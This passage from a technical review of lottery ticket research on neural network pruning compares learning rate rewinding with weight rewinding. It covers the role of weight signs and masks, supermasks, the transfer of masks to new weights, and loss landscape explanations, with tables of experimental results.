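A large learning rate explains why both kinds of rewinding beat fine-tuning, but not why learning rate rewinding also beats weight rewinding, since the two use the same schedule. Keeping the trained weights might lead to a better mask in the next round or make any given mask easier to train. Gadhikar and Burkholz (2024), in *Masks, Signs, and Learning Rate Rewinding*, separated these possibilities by taking the masks found by one method and training them with the other. They used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Their "IMP" rewinds to the end of warmup, so it is weight rewinding with a small k.

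Both explanations turned out to be partly right:

- Masks from learning rate rewinding did better than IMP's own masks even when IMP trained the weights. On CIFAR-100 this advantage disappeared above 95% sparsity.
- Learning rate rewinding trained IMP's masks to higher accuracy than IMP did, on all three datasets.
- It also did better on random masks, where neither method had any say in which weights survived.

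The second and third results needed a change to the method. On the harder datasets, some of the batch normalisation multipliers shrank towards zero over the rounds, which blocked whole channels. Gadhikar and Burkholz therefore reset the batch normalisation parameters in every round and kept the trained values of only the other weights. They also added warmup to each round.

### Early sign flips

One study traced the training advantage of learning rate rewinding over IMP to the signs of the weights. A positive weight can become negative only by passing through zero, where it may get stuck. With learning rate rewinding, most sign changes happened in the first few pruning rounds, while the network was still fairly dense, and the signs then stayed largely fixed. ResNet-50 on ImageNet made its sign changes by the third round. IMP returns every weight to its earlier sign at the start of each round,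 so the network has to repeat the same sign changes with fewer weights, and many signs flipped back and forth from round to round. *Sign-In to the Lottery* (2025) also found that signs settle early in methods that start from a dense network, but not in networks that are sparse from the beginning.

Gadhikar and Burkholz tested whether IMP does worse than learning rate rewinding because it loses the weights' signs. They gave IMP the mask and signs from learning rate rewinding but kept IMP's own rewound magnitudes. Accuracy rose to the level of learning rate rewinding on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, so the trained magnitudes were not needed when the mask and signs were right. But the replacement magnitudes came from a network that had already been through warmup, so the result does not show that random starting magnitudes would work. Other experiments with signs have given less favourable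 results.

Learning rate rewinding and iterative magnitude pruning (IMP) recovered from deliberate flips of weight signs only in some cases. On CIFAR-10, both recovered fully after 30% of the signs in each layer were flipped at 20% sparsity. Neither did on CIFAR-100, although learning rate rewinding still ended with higher accuracy than IMP without flips. Flipping 80% of the signs at 83% sparsity hurt learning rate rewinding more than IMP on CIFAR-100, and learning rate rewinding regained its normal accuracy only beyond 95% sparsity. Correcting signs seems to require spare weights, which a network at 83% sparsity no longer has.

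### A proof for one neuron

Gadhikar and Burkholz also proved that, in a network with a single hidden neuron, learning rate rewinding can recover from a wrong weight sign that makes IMP fail. The network computes a · max(0, w·x), where x is a list of d inputs, w holds one weight per input and a is the output weight. The target output is max(0, x₁), which depends only on the first input, so a good mask removes the other d − 1 input weights. The inputs are normally distributed, and training is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The starting weights satisfy a² = ‖w‖², and training preserves this equality.

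Take first the pruned network, which has one input x and one input weight w. With noise-free labels, its weights change over time as follows:

- if w > 0, then da/dt = Cw(1 − aw) and dw/dt = Ca(1 − aw);
- if w < 0, then da/dt = −Caw² and dw/dt = −Ca²w.

C is a positive constant that depends on the inputs that activate the neuron. What happens next depends only on the starting signs.

| Start | Course of training | Result |
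|---|---|---|
| a > 0, w > 0 | Balance makes a = w, so dw/dt = Cw(1 − w²) | Both reach 1, the correct answer |
| a < 0, w > 0 | Balance makes a = −w, so dw/dt = −Cw(1 + w²) | Both shrink to 0 |
| w < 0, either sign of a | The neuron is active only for negative inputs, where the correct output is 0 | Both shrink to 0 |

If each sign is equally likely, training from the initial values fails in three cases out of four.

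With several inputs, the neuron's activity depends on all of them, so even if w₁ starts negative, the neuron is active on some examples in which x₁ is positive. Training on these examples increases w₁, which can cross zero because the other weights keep the neuron active. The first, dense training run therefore corrects the sign of w₁ and shrinks the other input weights, and pruning then keeps w₁.

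Learning rate rewinding then continues with the corrected, positive w₁ and succeeds, whereas IMP resets w₁ to its negative starting value, now without the other inputs, and fails. Both methods fail when a is negative, because a could cross zero only if every input weight were zero at the same moment, which would switch the neuron off. Learning rate rewinding thus fails in half of the cases and IMP in three quarters. Simulations that pruned ten inputs to one over three rounds agreed with this.

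The theorem shows one way resetting can destroy useful information, but not how often this happens in a real network, where other neurons can make up for one that has died. It also assumes a reset to k = 0. In this model, IMP would work if it rewound to a later point, after w₁ had crossed zero.

### The effect of longer training

Another advantage of learning rate rewinding is that the surviving weights train for longer. A ResNet-50 at 16.8% density has been through eight rounds of pruning. If it is retrained for the full 90 epochs after each round, as Renda and colleagues recommend, its surviving weights have trained for 810 epochs. With weight rewinding, they have trained for 90, the same as the dense baseline.

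In *Cyclic Sparse Training*, Gadhikar, Nelaturu and Burkholz (2024) trained other networks with the repeated schedule used in learning rate rewinding. Dense networks trained this way usually beat the best pruned ones, so when learning rate rewinding outperforms a dense network trained once, pruning may not be the reason. They also trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with a random mask fixed from the start, for as many cycles as learning rate rewinding needed to reach the same sparsity.

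| Sparsity | Training cycles | Learning rate rewinding | Random mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | 5 | 92.00% | 92.20% |
| 79% | 8 | 91.71% | 90.51% |
| 95% | 15 | 89.06% | 85.67% |

Repetition explains the whole result at 59% sparsity but leaves a gap of 3.4 points at 95%. *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization* (2022) likewise found that longer training explained only part of the improvement from pruning with learning rate rewinding.

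The remaining gap depended on the weights as well as the mask. When Gadhikar and colleagues combined masks from learning rate rewinding with new random weights, the masks did no better than random ones, but they recovered the full accuracy with weights from a briefly trained dense network. This qualifies the earlier finding that learning rate rewinding produces better masks, because the weights in those experiments also came from a dense network after warmup.

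### Why learning rate rewinding does not test the hypothesis

Learning rate rewinding is often the better choice for producing an accurate sparse network. But *Find A Winning Sign* points out that the resulting networks are not winning tickets, because the method starts from trained weights.

They don't satisfy the revised hypothesis either, because the dense run has already used up all the training steps that it allows.

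Weight rewinding is relevant to the revised hypothesis only when k is small. Renda and colleagues found that it was reliably better than fine-tuning when they rewound the weights to a point between 10% and 75% of the way through training. A network three quarters trained is not an early starting point, so the relevant results are those near 10%. In those results, sparse networks came close to the best pruned networks of the time, although their weights had received no more updates than in one ordinary run.

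## What the mask contributes and what the starting weights contribute

Random reinitialisation replaces all of a subnetwork's starting weights at once, so a drop in accuracy could come from losing their signs, their magnitudes or the match between particular weights and connections. Later experiments changed each of these factors, and the mask, separately.

### Keeping only the signs

Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, repeated Frankle and Carbin's experiments on LeNet and the three Conv networks, but changed the tickets' starting weights in one of three ways:

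- They drew new values from the original distribution.
- They shuffled the surviving initial values within each layer.
- They gave all surviving weights in a layer the same magnitude, positive or negative, equal to the standard deviation of that layer's initial weights.

All three changes made the tickets train worse. But if each weight kept the sign of its initial value, all three worked about as well as the original ticket. The constant version discards the most information. If the standard deviation is 0.5, starting values of 0.4 and −0.3 become 0.5 and −0.5, so only the sign of each initial weight remains. Over five runs, Zhou and colleagues found no significant difference between this version and the original ticket.

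They concluded that a ticket trains well from any starting weights with the right signs, and that optimisers have difficulty moving a weight through zero. This would also explain why Frankle and Carbin's tickets tolerated a fair amount of noise in their starting weights, since moderate noise leaves most signs unchanged.

On ResNet-20, however, the signs from step 500 were not enough to reproduce the benefit of rewinding. One difference is that LeNet and the Conv networks have no normalisation layers, which mattered in the 2025 experiments.

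### Other rules for choosing the mask

Zhou and colleagues compared magnitude pruning with rules that rank weights by initial magnitude, by initial and final magnitude together, by distance moved, and by growth in magnitude. They also reversed three of the rules, for instance by keeping the weights with the smallest final magnitudes. Whenever one of these rules did better than random choice, its reverse did worse than random choice.

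Ranking weights by growth worked as well as ranking them by final size, and was slightly more accurate in Conv-2 and Conv-4. Magnitude pruning prefers a weight that shrank from 0.7 to 0.6 over one that grew from 0.1 to 0.5, while ranking by growth prefers the reverse. So more than one mask can work for the same starting weights. But every rule that produced subnetworks as accurate as the full network used the final weights, so the network had to be trained first.

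Pruning sets a deleted weight to zero and stops training it. To separate these effects, Zhou and colleagues froze the deleted weights at their initial values instead of at zero. Accuracy was clearly lower than with zeros, except at high sparsities, where so many zeros may leave too few working connections.

They suspected that zero was a good value because most of the deleted weights had been moving towards it anyway. They therefore set a deleted weight to zero only if it had shrunk during training, and otherwise froze it at its initial value. This matched ordinary pruning at low sparsities and beat it at high ones. Also starting the surviving weights at zero if they had shrunk helped further. In control experiments, zeroing the same number of deleted weights at random did worse, and zeroing only the ones that had grown did worst.

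These hybrid networks aren't sparse, because many of the frozen weights are not zero. But they are evidence that applying a mask has some of the same effect as training, since it moves many weights closer to the values they would have reached through training.

### Supermasks: accuracy before any training

Zhou and colleagues found that applying a mask can improve a network that has never been trained, as we would expect if masking does some of what training does. An untrained LeNet classifies about 10% of MNIST images correctly, which is chance, but with a magnitude-pruning mask it classifies nearly 40% correctly. They used the term "supermask" for a mask that raises an untrained network's accuracy above chance.

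A better rule kept weights that were large after training and had the same sign as at the start. The researchers also trained masks directly. They froze the initial weights, gave each one a probability of being kept, and used SGD to adjust the probabilities. Rescaling the remaining weights also helped. If a mask keeps a quarter of a layer, the remaining weights are multiplied by four. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, on MNIST for LeNet and CIFAR-10 for the other networks.

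| Mask and weights | LeNet | Conv-2 | Conv-4 | Conv-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sign rule, initial weights | 79.3 | 22.3 | 23.7 | 24.0 |
| Same-sign rule, constants with initial signs | 86.3 | 37.4 | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Trained mask, initial weights | 95.3 | 64.4 | 65.4 | 65.3 |
| Trained mask, constants, rescaled | 98.0 | 66.0 | 72.5 | 76.5 |
| No mask, trained weights | 97.7 | 69.2 | 75.4 | 78.3 |

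Each supermask figure is the best over all the sparsities tried, and the trained masks deleted anywhere from 7% to 89% of the weights. The table therefore shows how accurate a supermask can be, but not at what density. Much of the accuracy comes from training the mask. In Conv-6, the rules based on trained weights reach at most 41%, while a trained mask comes within two percentage points of the accuracy of ordinary training.

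A subnetwork's accuracy before training is a poor predictor of its accuracy after training. The same-sign rule produced the most accurate untrained subnetworks, but after Zhou and colleagues trained them, these subnetworks were slightly less accurate than those from plain magnitude pruning.

*Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* examines how a mask can select good starting values, using a toy model in which features are patterns of signs. It compared a random mask with a ticket's mask of the same size. Overall, 37% of places under either mask were at most one wrong sign away from a finished pattern at initialisation. But among the places that later held finished patterns, 69% had started that close under the ticket's mask, compared with 55% under the random one.

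Work on supermasks continues separately from work on training tickets. *Double-Scoring* (2026) proposes evolving the distribution from which each layer draws its random weights, so that networks start with many easily found supermasks for a family of tasks.

### Shuffling the mask

Shuffling the mask within each layer gave its clearest result with methods that prune before training. SNIP multiplies each weight by its gradient to estimate how much the loss depends on it. GraSP uses second derivatives to find the weights whose removal would least harm gradient flow. SynFlow uses no data. It scores each weight by the strength of all the paths that run through it and prunes in 100 small steps.

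Frankle and colleagues tested SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow, three methods that prune a network at initialisation. None lost accuracy when the researchers shuffled which weights were pruned within each layer, so the methods' useful contribution is how much to prune each layer. New starting weights made no difference either. The researchers then inverted the scores, deleting the weights that each method ranked as most important. SNIP and SynFlow got worse, as expected, but GraSP did equally well, which casts doubt on the reasoning behind it.

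Pruning untrained weights by magnitude, which uses no training data, is competitive with all three because standard initialisation gives layers different spreads of weights, and this also leads to useful proportions of weights being kept in each layer. When Frankle and colleagues gave every layer the same spread, magnitude pruning did no better than random pruning.

Shuffling even improved SynFlow in two networks at extreme sparsities. SynFlow tends to delete whole neurons because when a neuron loses some connections, fewer paths run through its remaining ones, which lowers their scores. At 93.1% sparsity, it had removed 52% of the channels in VGG-16, but after shuffling, almost none were empty.

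Choosing only what proportion of weights to keep in each layer lowers accuracy. In VGG-16, SNIP and SynFlow kept the full network's accuracy with up to 59% of the weights removed, compared with 93.1% for one-shot magnitude pruning after training. In ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, no method that pruned before training kept full accuracy at any nontrivial sparsity.

In *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, Su, Chen and colleagues (2020) independently reached the same conclusion and also tested whether the pruning methods need real data. They ran SNIP, GraSP and the one-shot lottery ticket procedure on images with scrambled pixels and random labels, then trained the resulting subnetworks on the real images. These subnetworks were as accurate as those with masks made from the real data.

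They then replaced the pruning methods with a formula for how many weights to keep in each layer. In a ResNet with L layers, the fraction kept in layer l is proportional to (L − l + 1)² + (L − l + 1), except that the output layer always keeps 30%. In a four-layer network, the first three layers would keep fractions in the ratio 20 : 12 : 6. The weights kept within each layer are chosen at random. For VGG networks, the formula makes the fraction fall more steeply with depth. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent. The unpruned VGG-19 reached 93.70% and the unpruned ResNet-32 94.62%.

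| Method | VGG-19, 10% density | VGG-19, 2% density | ResNet-32, 10% density | ResNet-32, 2% density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot ticket, k = 0 | 93.66 | 10.00 | 92.61 | 88.92 |
| SNIP | 93.65 | 81.37 | 92.81 | 87.94 |
| GraSP | 93.01 | 91.90 | 92.79 | 89.21 |
| Random choice with the formula | 93.77 | 92.45 | 92.97 | 89.10 |

The 10% accuracy is chance level, a result of layer collapse, which the formula avoids by fixing every layer's share in advance.

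In the first row, a mask made by training the full network does no better than a random one. This doesn't refute the lottery ticket hypothesis, because these subnetworks weren't winning tickets in any interesting sense. The ResNet-32 subnetwork is two points less accurate than the full network even at 10% density. The VGG-19 subnetwork matches the full network at that density, but so does a randomly pruned network with well-chosen layer shares, so the sparsity is trivial. Su and colleagues tested deep networks with standard training and k = 0, a setting where the procedure had already failed. Their result is weak evidence about LeNet, or about VGG networks trained with warmup.

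### Masks that depend on individual weights

Frankle and colleagues found that when both the mask and the starting weights came from a trained network, shuffling the mask or reinitialising the weights lowered accuracy. SNIP, SynFlow and magnitude pruning became more accurate, and more sensitive to shuffling, when applied later in training. Their insensitivity to which individual weights are removed therefore results from pruning at initialisation rather than from the methods themselves.

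The same experiments show that good starting weights are available long before a good mask is. In ResNet-20, a mask made at the end of training worked well with the weights from step 1,000. Magnitude pruning based on the current weights did not reach the same accuracy until step 25,000. In ResNet-18, the corresponding steps were 1,000 and 36,000.

Su and colleagues tested learning rate rewinding by keeping the mask and shuffling the trained values of the surviving weights within each layer. The accuracy of a ResNet-32 at 10% density fell from 94.14% to 92.38%, about the level of their k = 0 ticket. This shows that the trained values have to be in the right places. Su and colleagues took it as evidence that the network's connections could not be changed at random, but this test did not change the connections. Making the mask from half of the training data also lowered accuracy, to 93.01%.

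The accuracy of a mask chosen very early can also depend on which individual weights it keeps, if the method searches hard enough. Arora and Teuscher applied shuffling, reinitialisation and inverted scores to the masks from their gradient-based search, including a version that prunes a ResNet-20 at initialisation. The intact subnetworks were consistently more accurate than the altered ones, most clearly at high sparsities. The search kept roughly the same proportion of each layer as other methods, so its advantage came from the particular weights it chose. It takes more computation than SNIP because it optimises a survival probability for every weight in the dense network.

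### Whether repeated runs find the same mask

If a few weights hold lucky starting values, repeated pruning runs from the same initialisation might be expected to keep those weights. Grosse and Backes (2020), in *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?*, tested this with a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing) and CIFAR-10, and with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. For each combination of network and dataset, they drew five initialisations and ran iterative pruning five times from each one with different SGD noise, giving ten pairs of masks per initialisation and fifty per combination.

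Two independent masks that each keep 10% of a layer share 1% of its weights by chance, or about 5% of the weights that either mask keeps. The overlaps that Grosse and Backes measured were scattered around the chance level in nearly every layer. They also counted the weights that appeared in all five masks at 50% density. By chance, these would make up 0.5⁴, or 6.3%, of each mask. In the small networks, they made up about 7% to 10%.

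An initialisation seems to contain many usable subnetworks, and training noise seems to determine which one iterative magnitude pruning finds. When Grosse and Backes removed part of the randomness from training, the masks overlapped more than they would by chance, even between networks trained on different datasets. This role for training noise is consistent with the instability of larger networks at initialisation.

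The result warrants caution. In the small networks, accuracy was already falling at the higher sparsities used for the comparison, so some of the masks did not define winning tickets. The paper's text and captions also give different sparsities for CIFAR-10. Finally, an overlap no greater than chance is surprising, because Zhou and colleagues describe initial and final weights as positively correlated. A weight that starts large should therefore tend to survive in every run, which alone would raise the overlap somewhat above chance.

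*On Iterative Neural Network Pruning, Reinitialization, and the Similarity of Masks* (2020) compares LeNet masks made with rewinding to those made with fine-tuning. It keeps the pruning rule and random seed the same, which makes the comparison easier to interpret. It measures how much two masks differ by their Jaccard distance, which is the fraction of the weights kept by at least one mask that are not kept by both.

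Two masks could also look unrelated because the same neurons appear in a different order. Grosse and Backes rejected this explanation because their subnetworks never gave identical outputs. That rules out exact reorderings, but two runs could still find roughly the same network with its neurons rearranged.

### Fitting a mask to a new initialisation

In *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025) asked whether a mask fails with new starting weights because of the order of the neurons. The tenth neuron in one network may learn the same function as the fortieth in another, and the mask would then remove the wrong connections.

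1. Train two dense networks, A and B, from different random initialisations.
2. Prune A iteratively and save the mask.
3. Record how the neurons of both networks respond to training images. Layer by layer, find the order of A's neurons that correlates best with B's.
4. Reorder the mask in the same way.
5. Apply the reordered mask to B's weights from epoch k, and train.

The table gives test accuracy in per cent at 10% density. Full runs lasted 200 epochs on the CIFAR datasets and 80 on ImageNet.

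| Network and data | k (epochs) | A's mask, A's weights | A's mask, B's weights | Reordered mask, B's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0 | 89.45 | 88.47 | 88.59 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 25 | 91.43 | 88.78 | 89.97 |
| ResNet-20, 16 times wider, CIFAR-10 | 25 | 96.19 | 95.66 | 96.11 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 25 | 90.91 | 89.80 | 90.76 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 25 | 65.15 | 59.44 | 61.32 |
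| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 25 | 70.74 | 64.77 | 66.37 |

At k = 25, reordering recovers 45% of the lost accuracy in the ordinary ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and 85% in the wide one, but only 27% in ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Finding the best order is computationally hard, and the approximate method works better on wide networks. Adnan and colleagues suggest that poor matching explains the large ImageNet gap, and that the matching was poor partly because it used only a small part of the training images. That's plausible, but the experiment can't distinguish a bad match from a mask that doesn't fit B even in the best order.

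Reordering achieves little at random initialisation, the case mentioned in the title. At k = 0, reordering raises the accuracy of ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 by 0.12 points, which is within the variation between runs. The gains appear once B has trained for several epochs as a dense network.

The table also gives evidence about why rewinding works. Starting ResNet-20 at epoch 25 instead of epoch 0 raises its CIFAR-10 accuracy by two points with its own mask, but by only 0.3 points with a mask from another network. Early dense training helps a sparse network much more if the mask fits the weights that the training produced.

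Reordered masks lead to more varied solutions than lottery tickets do. Adnan and colleagues trained one ResNet-20 ticket five times, and pairs of the resulting networks disagreed on an average of 3.5% of test images. For five networks with reordered masks, the figure was 10.7%. Averaging the predictions of these five networks gave 91.75% accuracy, slightly above the 91.43% from the five ticket runs, although each network alone was almost two points less accurate than a trained ticket. Reordering the mask doesn't save any computation, since it requires training two dense networks first.

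### Carrying learned signs to new weights

Zhou and colleagues kept the weights' initial signs. Two papers from 2025 instead combined the weights' signs after training with new random magnitudes.

In *Find A Winning Sign*, Oh, Baik and Lee obtained masks and signs from learning rate rewinding. On CIFAR-100, networks with the learned mask and signs but new magnitudes did about as well as networks with the mask alone, and far worse than the original network the mask and signs came from. This agreed with the earlier failure in ResNet-20. But when the researchers also kept the trained parameters of the normalisation layers, the new networks roughly matched the original's accuracy.

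Signs can't show what a normalisation layer has learned, because its multipliers start at 1 and almost always stay positive, and its added constants start at 0, which has no sign. Oh and colleagues therefore changed the training method to make the network depend less on these parameters. At every training step, their method, AWS, replaces the normalisation parameters ψ with αψ + (1 − α)ψ₀, where ψ₀ holds their initial values and α is a random number between 0 and 1, so the network has to work across the whole range between the initial and trained values. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in per cent.

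| | ResNet-50, 27% density | ResNet-50, 14% density | MobileNetV2, 21% density | MLP-Mixer, 11% density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network | 75.26 | 75.26 | 69.42 | 59.57 |
| Learning rate rewinding | 75.11 | 74.58 | 67.76 | 58.61 |
| Its mask and signs, new magnitudes | 73.20 | 71.94 | 64.03 | 56.91 |
| AWS | 74.48 | 73.63 | 66.17 | 58.77 |
| Its mask and signs, new magnitudes | 74.65 | 73.65 | 66.02 | 58.62 |

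With AWS, the new network is as accurate as the one that supplied its signs, which is strong evidence that the trained magnitudes of ordinary weights are not needed. But none of the transferred networks in the table comes within 0.2 points of the dense network, the margin that Frankle and colleagues allowed, although the ResNet-50 at 27% density is only 0.6 points short. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-32 with transferred signs stayed close to the dense network down to about 10% density. Unlike the other networks, VGG-11 did about as well with signs from ordinary learning rate rewinding as with signs from AWS.

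In *Sign-In to the Lottery*, Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues ran a similar test with three other ways of producing a sparse network. AC/DC alternates between dense and sparse training, RiGL changes which connections are present during training, and STR learns thresholds below which weights become zero. The table gives the ImageNet accuracy, in per cent, of a ResNet-50 at 10% density.

| Start of sparse training | AC/DC | RiGL | STR |
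|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 74.68 | 73.75 | 73.65 |
| Learned mask and final signs | 74.88 | 73.74 | 73.77 |
| Learned mask and signs from epoch 10 | 73.97 | 73.32 | 71.70 |
| Learned mask and final magnitudes, random signs | 70.94 | 72.40 | 68.35 |
| Learned mask, random weights | 70.60 | 71.89 | 68.38 |

Combining the mask with the final signs recovers the whole result, while combining it with the final magnitudes does hardly better than the mask alone. A random mask with random weights reached 71.56% in the same setting, so without the right signs, the masks from AC/DC and STR were worse than random ones. About half of all signs changed during training, as many as would differ between two random sets. The network therefore learned the signs that matter here, mostly by epoch 10, rather than starting with them.

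The papers disagree about whether signs and a mask are enough in ResNet-50 without a special method such as AWS. Their signs came from different training procedures, and the normalisation parameters may have had different effects. A direct comparison on the same masks would settle this.

Neither result satisfies the original lottery ticket hypothesis. A new random initialisation matches the learned signs on only about half of the surviving weights, so the experimenter has to flip the signs of the rest, and the network that trains is no longer a subnetwork of the random one.

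### Trying to learn the signs during sparse training

Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues also tried to learn the signs without a dense network. Their method, Sign-In, replaces each weight θ with a product of two trainable numbers, u·v, chosen so that the difference β = u² − v² starts out positive. This scales each gradient step on θ by u² + v², which cannot fall below β. If β shrank to zero, the weight would slow to a stop as it approached zero and could not change sign. Noise and weight decay shrink β, so the method restores it at regular intervals without changing θ.

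In the one-neuron model of learning rate rewinding, this fixes a case that dense training does not, in which the output weight a starts negative and the input weight w starts positive. If a has a larger β than w, a moves faster and crosses zero while w is still positive. Both can then grow to the correct values.

Sign-In can't help if w itself starts negative, the case that dense training can fix. To change sign, w would have to pass through zero, where the neuron outputs zero for every input and both gradients are zero. *Sign-In to the Lottery* proves that no continuous reparameterization avoids this problem.

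Sign-In's gains on real networks were consistent but small. With a random mask at 10% density, it raised the accuracy of ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 from 86.25% to 87.83% and of ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 71.56% to 72.19%, which is about 2.5 points below AC/DC.

### Which ingredients are necessary and which are sufficient

In LeNet and the Conv networks, a sparse subnetwork trains to full accuracy if it uses a mask from a trained network and the signs of the starting weights, even without their original magnitudes. Several pruning rules produce masks that work. At high sparsities, the mask alone is not enough.

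When deeper networks are reset to step 0 and trained at the standard learning rate, a subnetwork's accuracy depends mostly on the share of weights kept in each layer. The particular connections and starting values that magnitude pruning selects add little, and the subnetworks fall short of full accuracy except at trivial sparsities.

To come close to full accuracy at nontrivial sparsities, deeper networks need both a mask that selects individual connections and starting weights that contain information from training. Weights rewound to an early training step are sufficient, and in some networks so are learned signs with random magnitudes, provided the normalisation layers don't interfere. Learned magnitudes with random signs are not sufficient. A mask moved to an independent random initialisation loses most of its benefit, and reordering the mask to fit the new network restores a useful part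 of that benefit only after the new network has had some dense training.

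## Why these subnetworks train: evidence from the loss landscape

In deeper networks, a sparse subnetwork trains to full accuracy only if its mask and starting weights both retain information from earlier training. Researchers try to identify this information by studying the loss landscape, which is the loss as a function of the network's weights. Training changes the weights to reduce the loss.

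### Landscapes, basins and slices

In a network with only two weights, each pair of values is a point on a map, and the loss is the height of the ground at that point. Training starts somewhere on the map and moves downhill. A real network's map has one dimension for every weight, so nobody can draw it, but distances and straight lines work the same way.

A basin is a connected region of the loss landscape where loss is low. *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win* (Evci, Ioannou and colleagues, 2020) adds that every point in a basin can be joined to at least one other point in it by a straight line with no loss barrier.

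Deleting weights confines training to the slice of the loss landscape where those weights are zero. In a network with three weights, deleting the third leaves a plane. The mask determines the slice, and the starting weights determine where in the slice training begins. A sparse network can therefore fail because its slice contains no points with low loss, or because training does not reach the ones it contains.

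Two-dimensional plots of these landscapes are popular but can mislead because they show so few of the directions in weight space. The results in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Winning Lottery Tickets* (Bain, 2021) contradict earlier claims that certain projections show how trainable a network is.

### Gradient flow does not explain it

Perhaps tickets get a stronger training signal. Gradient flow, the squared length of the gradient, measures this signal. Gradient flow times the learning rate approximates how much the next step will lower the loss.

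Sparse networks often start with very little gradient flow. Standard initialisation sets the variance of a neuron's weights by the number of inputs it would have in a dense layer. If most of those inputs are missing, the neuron's weighted sum is too small, and the signal fades from layer to layer. Evci and colleagues corrected this by setting the variance to 2 divided by the number of inputs the neuron still has. For a neuron with 4 of its 100 inputs left, the variance is 0.5 instead of 0.02.

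The correction greatly improved accuracy in networks without batch normalisation. It raised the accuracy of LeNet-5, a small convolutional network for MNIST, from 11% to 90% at 98% sparsity. It also raised the accuracy of VGG-16 on ImageNet from 51.8% to 62.5% at 80% sparsity, but did not improve ResNet-50.

However, lottery tickets also had poor gradient flow, yet they trained well. At the start of training, their gradient flow was about as weak as that of a badly initialised random network with the same mask. At 80% sparsity, a ResNet-50 ticket reached 75.8% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 70.6% from random starting weights.

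Arora and Teuscher later tested the idea by searching for masks that maximise the length of the gradient. At initialisation, the search found subnetworks with gradients orders of magnitude larger than those from other methods, but maximising the gradient was a particularly poor way to choose an accurate subnetwork.

### Relearning the pruned solution

Evci and colleagues proposed instead that training returns a ticket to the solution its mask came from. They first pruned a network gradually during a single training run to get a trained sparse network, the pruned solution. They then reset its surviving weights to their values at step 0 for LeNet-5 (95% sparse) and at about epoch 6 for ResNet-50 (80% sparse). For comparison, they trained networks with the same masks from random weights. Networks with the same mask lie in the same slice, so the distances between them are easy to compare.

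The LeNet-5 tickets started 13.6 units from the pruned solution, and the random networks started 17.5 units away. After training, the random networks were more than three times as far from it as the tickets were. For ResNet-50, the final distances were 39 for the tickets and 216 for the random networks.

Next they measured the loss along straight lines between trained networks in weight space. They found no barrier between a trained ticket and the pruned solution, but they did find one between the pruned solution and a network trained from random weights.

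Two networks in one basin could still compute different functions, so Evci and colleagues also compared the networks' predictions. Each row of the table gives percentages for five networks. "Combined" is the accuracy of the five networks' pooled predictions.

| Networks | Accuracy | Combined | Disagreement with each other | Disagreement with pruned solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, ticket | 98.52 | 98.58 | 0.43 | 0.89 |
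| LeNet-5, random start | 97.04 | 98.00 | 3.16 | 2.78 |
| LeNet-5, separately pruned | 98.30 | 99.07 | 2.14 | 1.97 |
| ResNet-50, ticket | 75.73 | 76.27 | 8.94 | 9.41 |
| ResNet-50, random start | 71.16 | 74.05 | 20.39 | 20.33 |
| ResNet-50, separately pruned | 75.65 | 77.80 | 16.20 | 16.23 |

The tickets agree with the pruned solution far more than equally accurate networks from other pruning runs do. Pooling the tickets adds little accuracy because they make mostly the same mistakes. A shared starting point can't explain this, since the five LeNet-5 networks in the second row also shared one. The tickets disagreed with the pruned solution on 0.89% of the test images, barely more than the 0.77% for networks that resumed training from that solution.

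This would explain why tickets tolerate moderate noise in their starting weights but not shuffling, which changes the weights enough to move them out of the basin.

The evidence has gaps. Evci and colleagues tested only one sparsity per network, using masks from gradual pruning instead of IMP. The ResNet-50 tickets, unlike the random networks, had already been through six epochs of the run that led to the pruned solution, which would bring the tickets closer to it regardless of the mask. Similarity to the pruned solution also doesn't show that tickets succeed because they relearn it.

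### Forcing a network to find something new

Maene and colleagues tested that causal claim, which they call the "regurgitating tickets interpretation". The test required winning tickets in a network where IMP normally fails at k = 0, and they got these by making training more stable, mainly with larger batches.

With the usual batch size of 128, ResNet-20 tickets on CIFAR-10 did no better than reinitialised networks. With batches of 1,024 or 2,048, they did clearly better. Results at 512 fell in between, and ten epochs of warmup made a noticeable difference at that size. The error barrier between copies trained with different noise shrank over the same range of batch sizes. IMP therefore fails at k = 0 partly because of the training method, and its failure doesn't show that the network has no winning tickets.

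Their claim that this works for "large networks" goes too far, though. ResNet-20 is small, and for ResNet-50 they lacked the memory for bigger batches, so they lowered the learning rate from 0.4 to 0.1 instead. That reduced the full network's accuracy by 4 points and narrowed the ticket's shortfall only from 2.4 points to 2.0. Even on ResNet-20, the large-batch tickets were less accurate than rewound ones.

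With stable training in place, they changed the loss so that each round had to find a new solution. If θ is the current set of weights and θ₁, …, θₙ are the trained weights from earlier rounds, all restricted to the connections that survive, the extra penalty is

(λ/n) · [cos²(θ, θ₁) + … + cos²(θ, θₙ)],

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two sets of weights. The penalty disappears when the new solution is at right angles to all the earlier ones. With λ = 2, IMP lost its advantage completely and did about as well as random reinitialisation. LeNet and Conv-4 behaved in the same way.

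When Maene and colleagues penalised similarity to only the latest solution, the network went back to the one before it, and IMP could still find tickets, though weaker ones. This unintended return makes the result more convincing. Under ordinary noisy training, they also reversed the penalty to pull the network towards its earlier solutions. IMP then found tickets where it had previously failed, although these did not fully match the results of rewinding.

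The penalty had no noticeable effect on reinitialised networks, which Maene and colleagues took as a sign that it does no general harm. This control is limited because reinitialised networks already ended up nearly at right angles to the earlier solutions, so the penalty had little to change. The penalty may still hurt any network that starts near a good region of the loss landscape and has to leave it, though that is close to what the interpretation claims.

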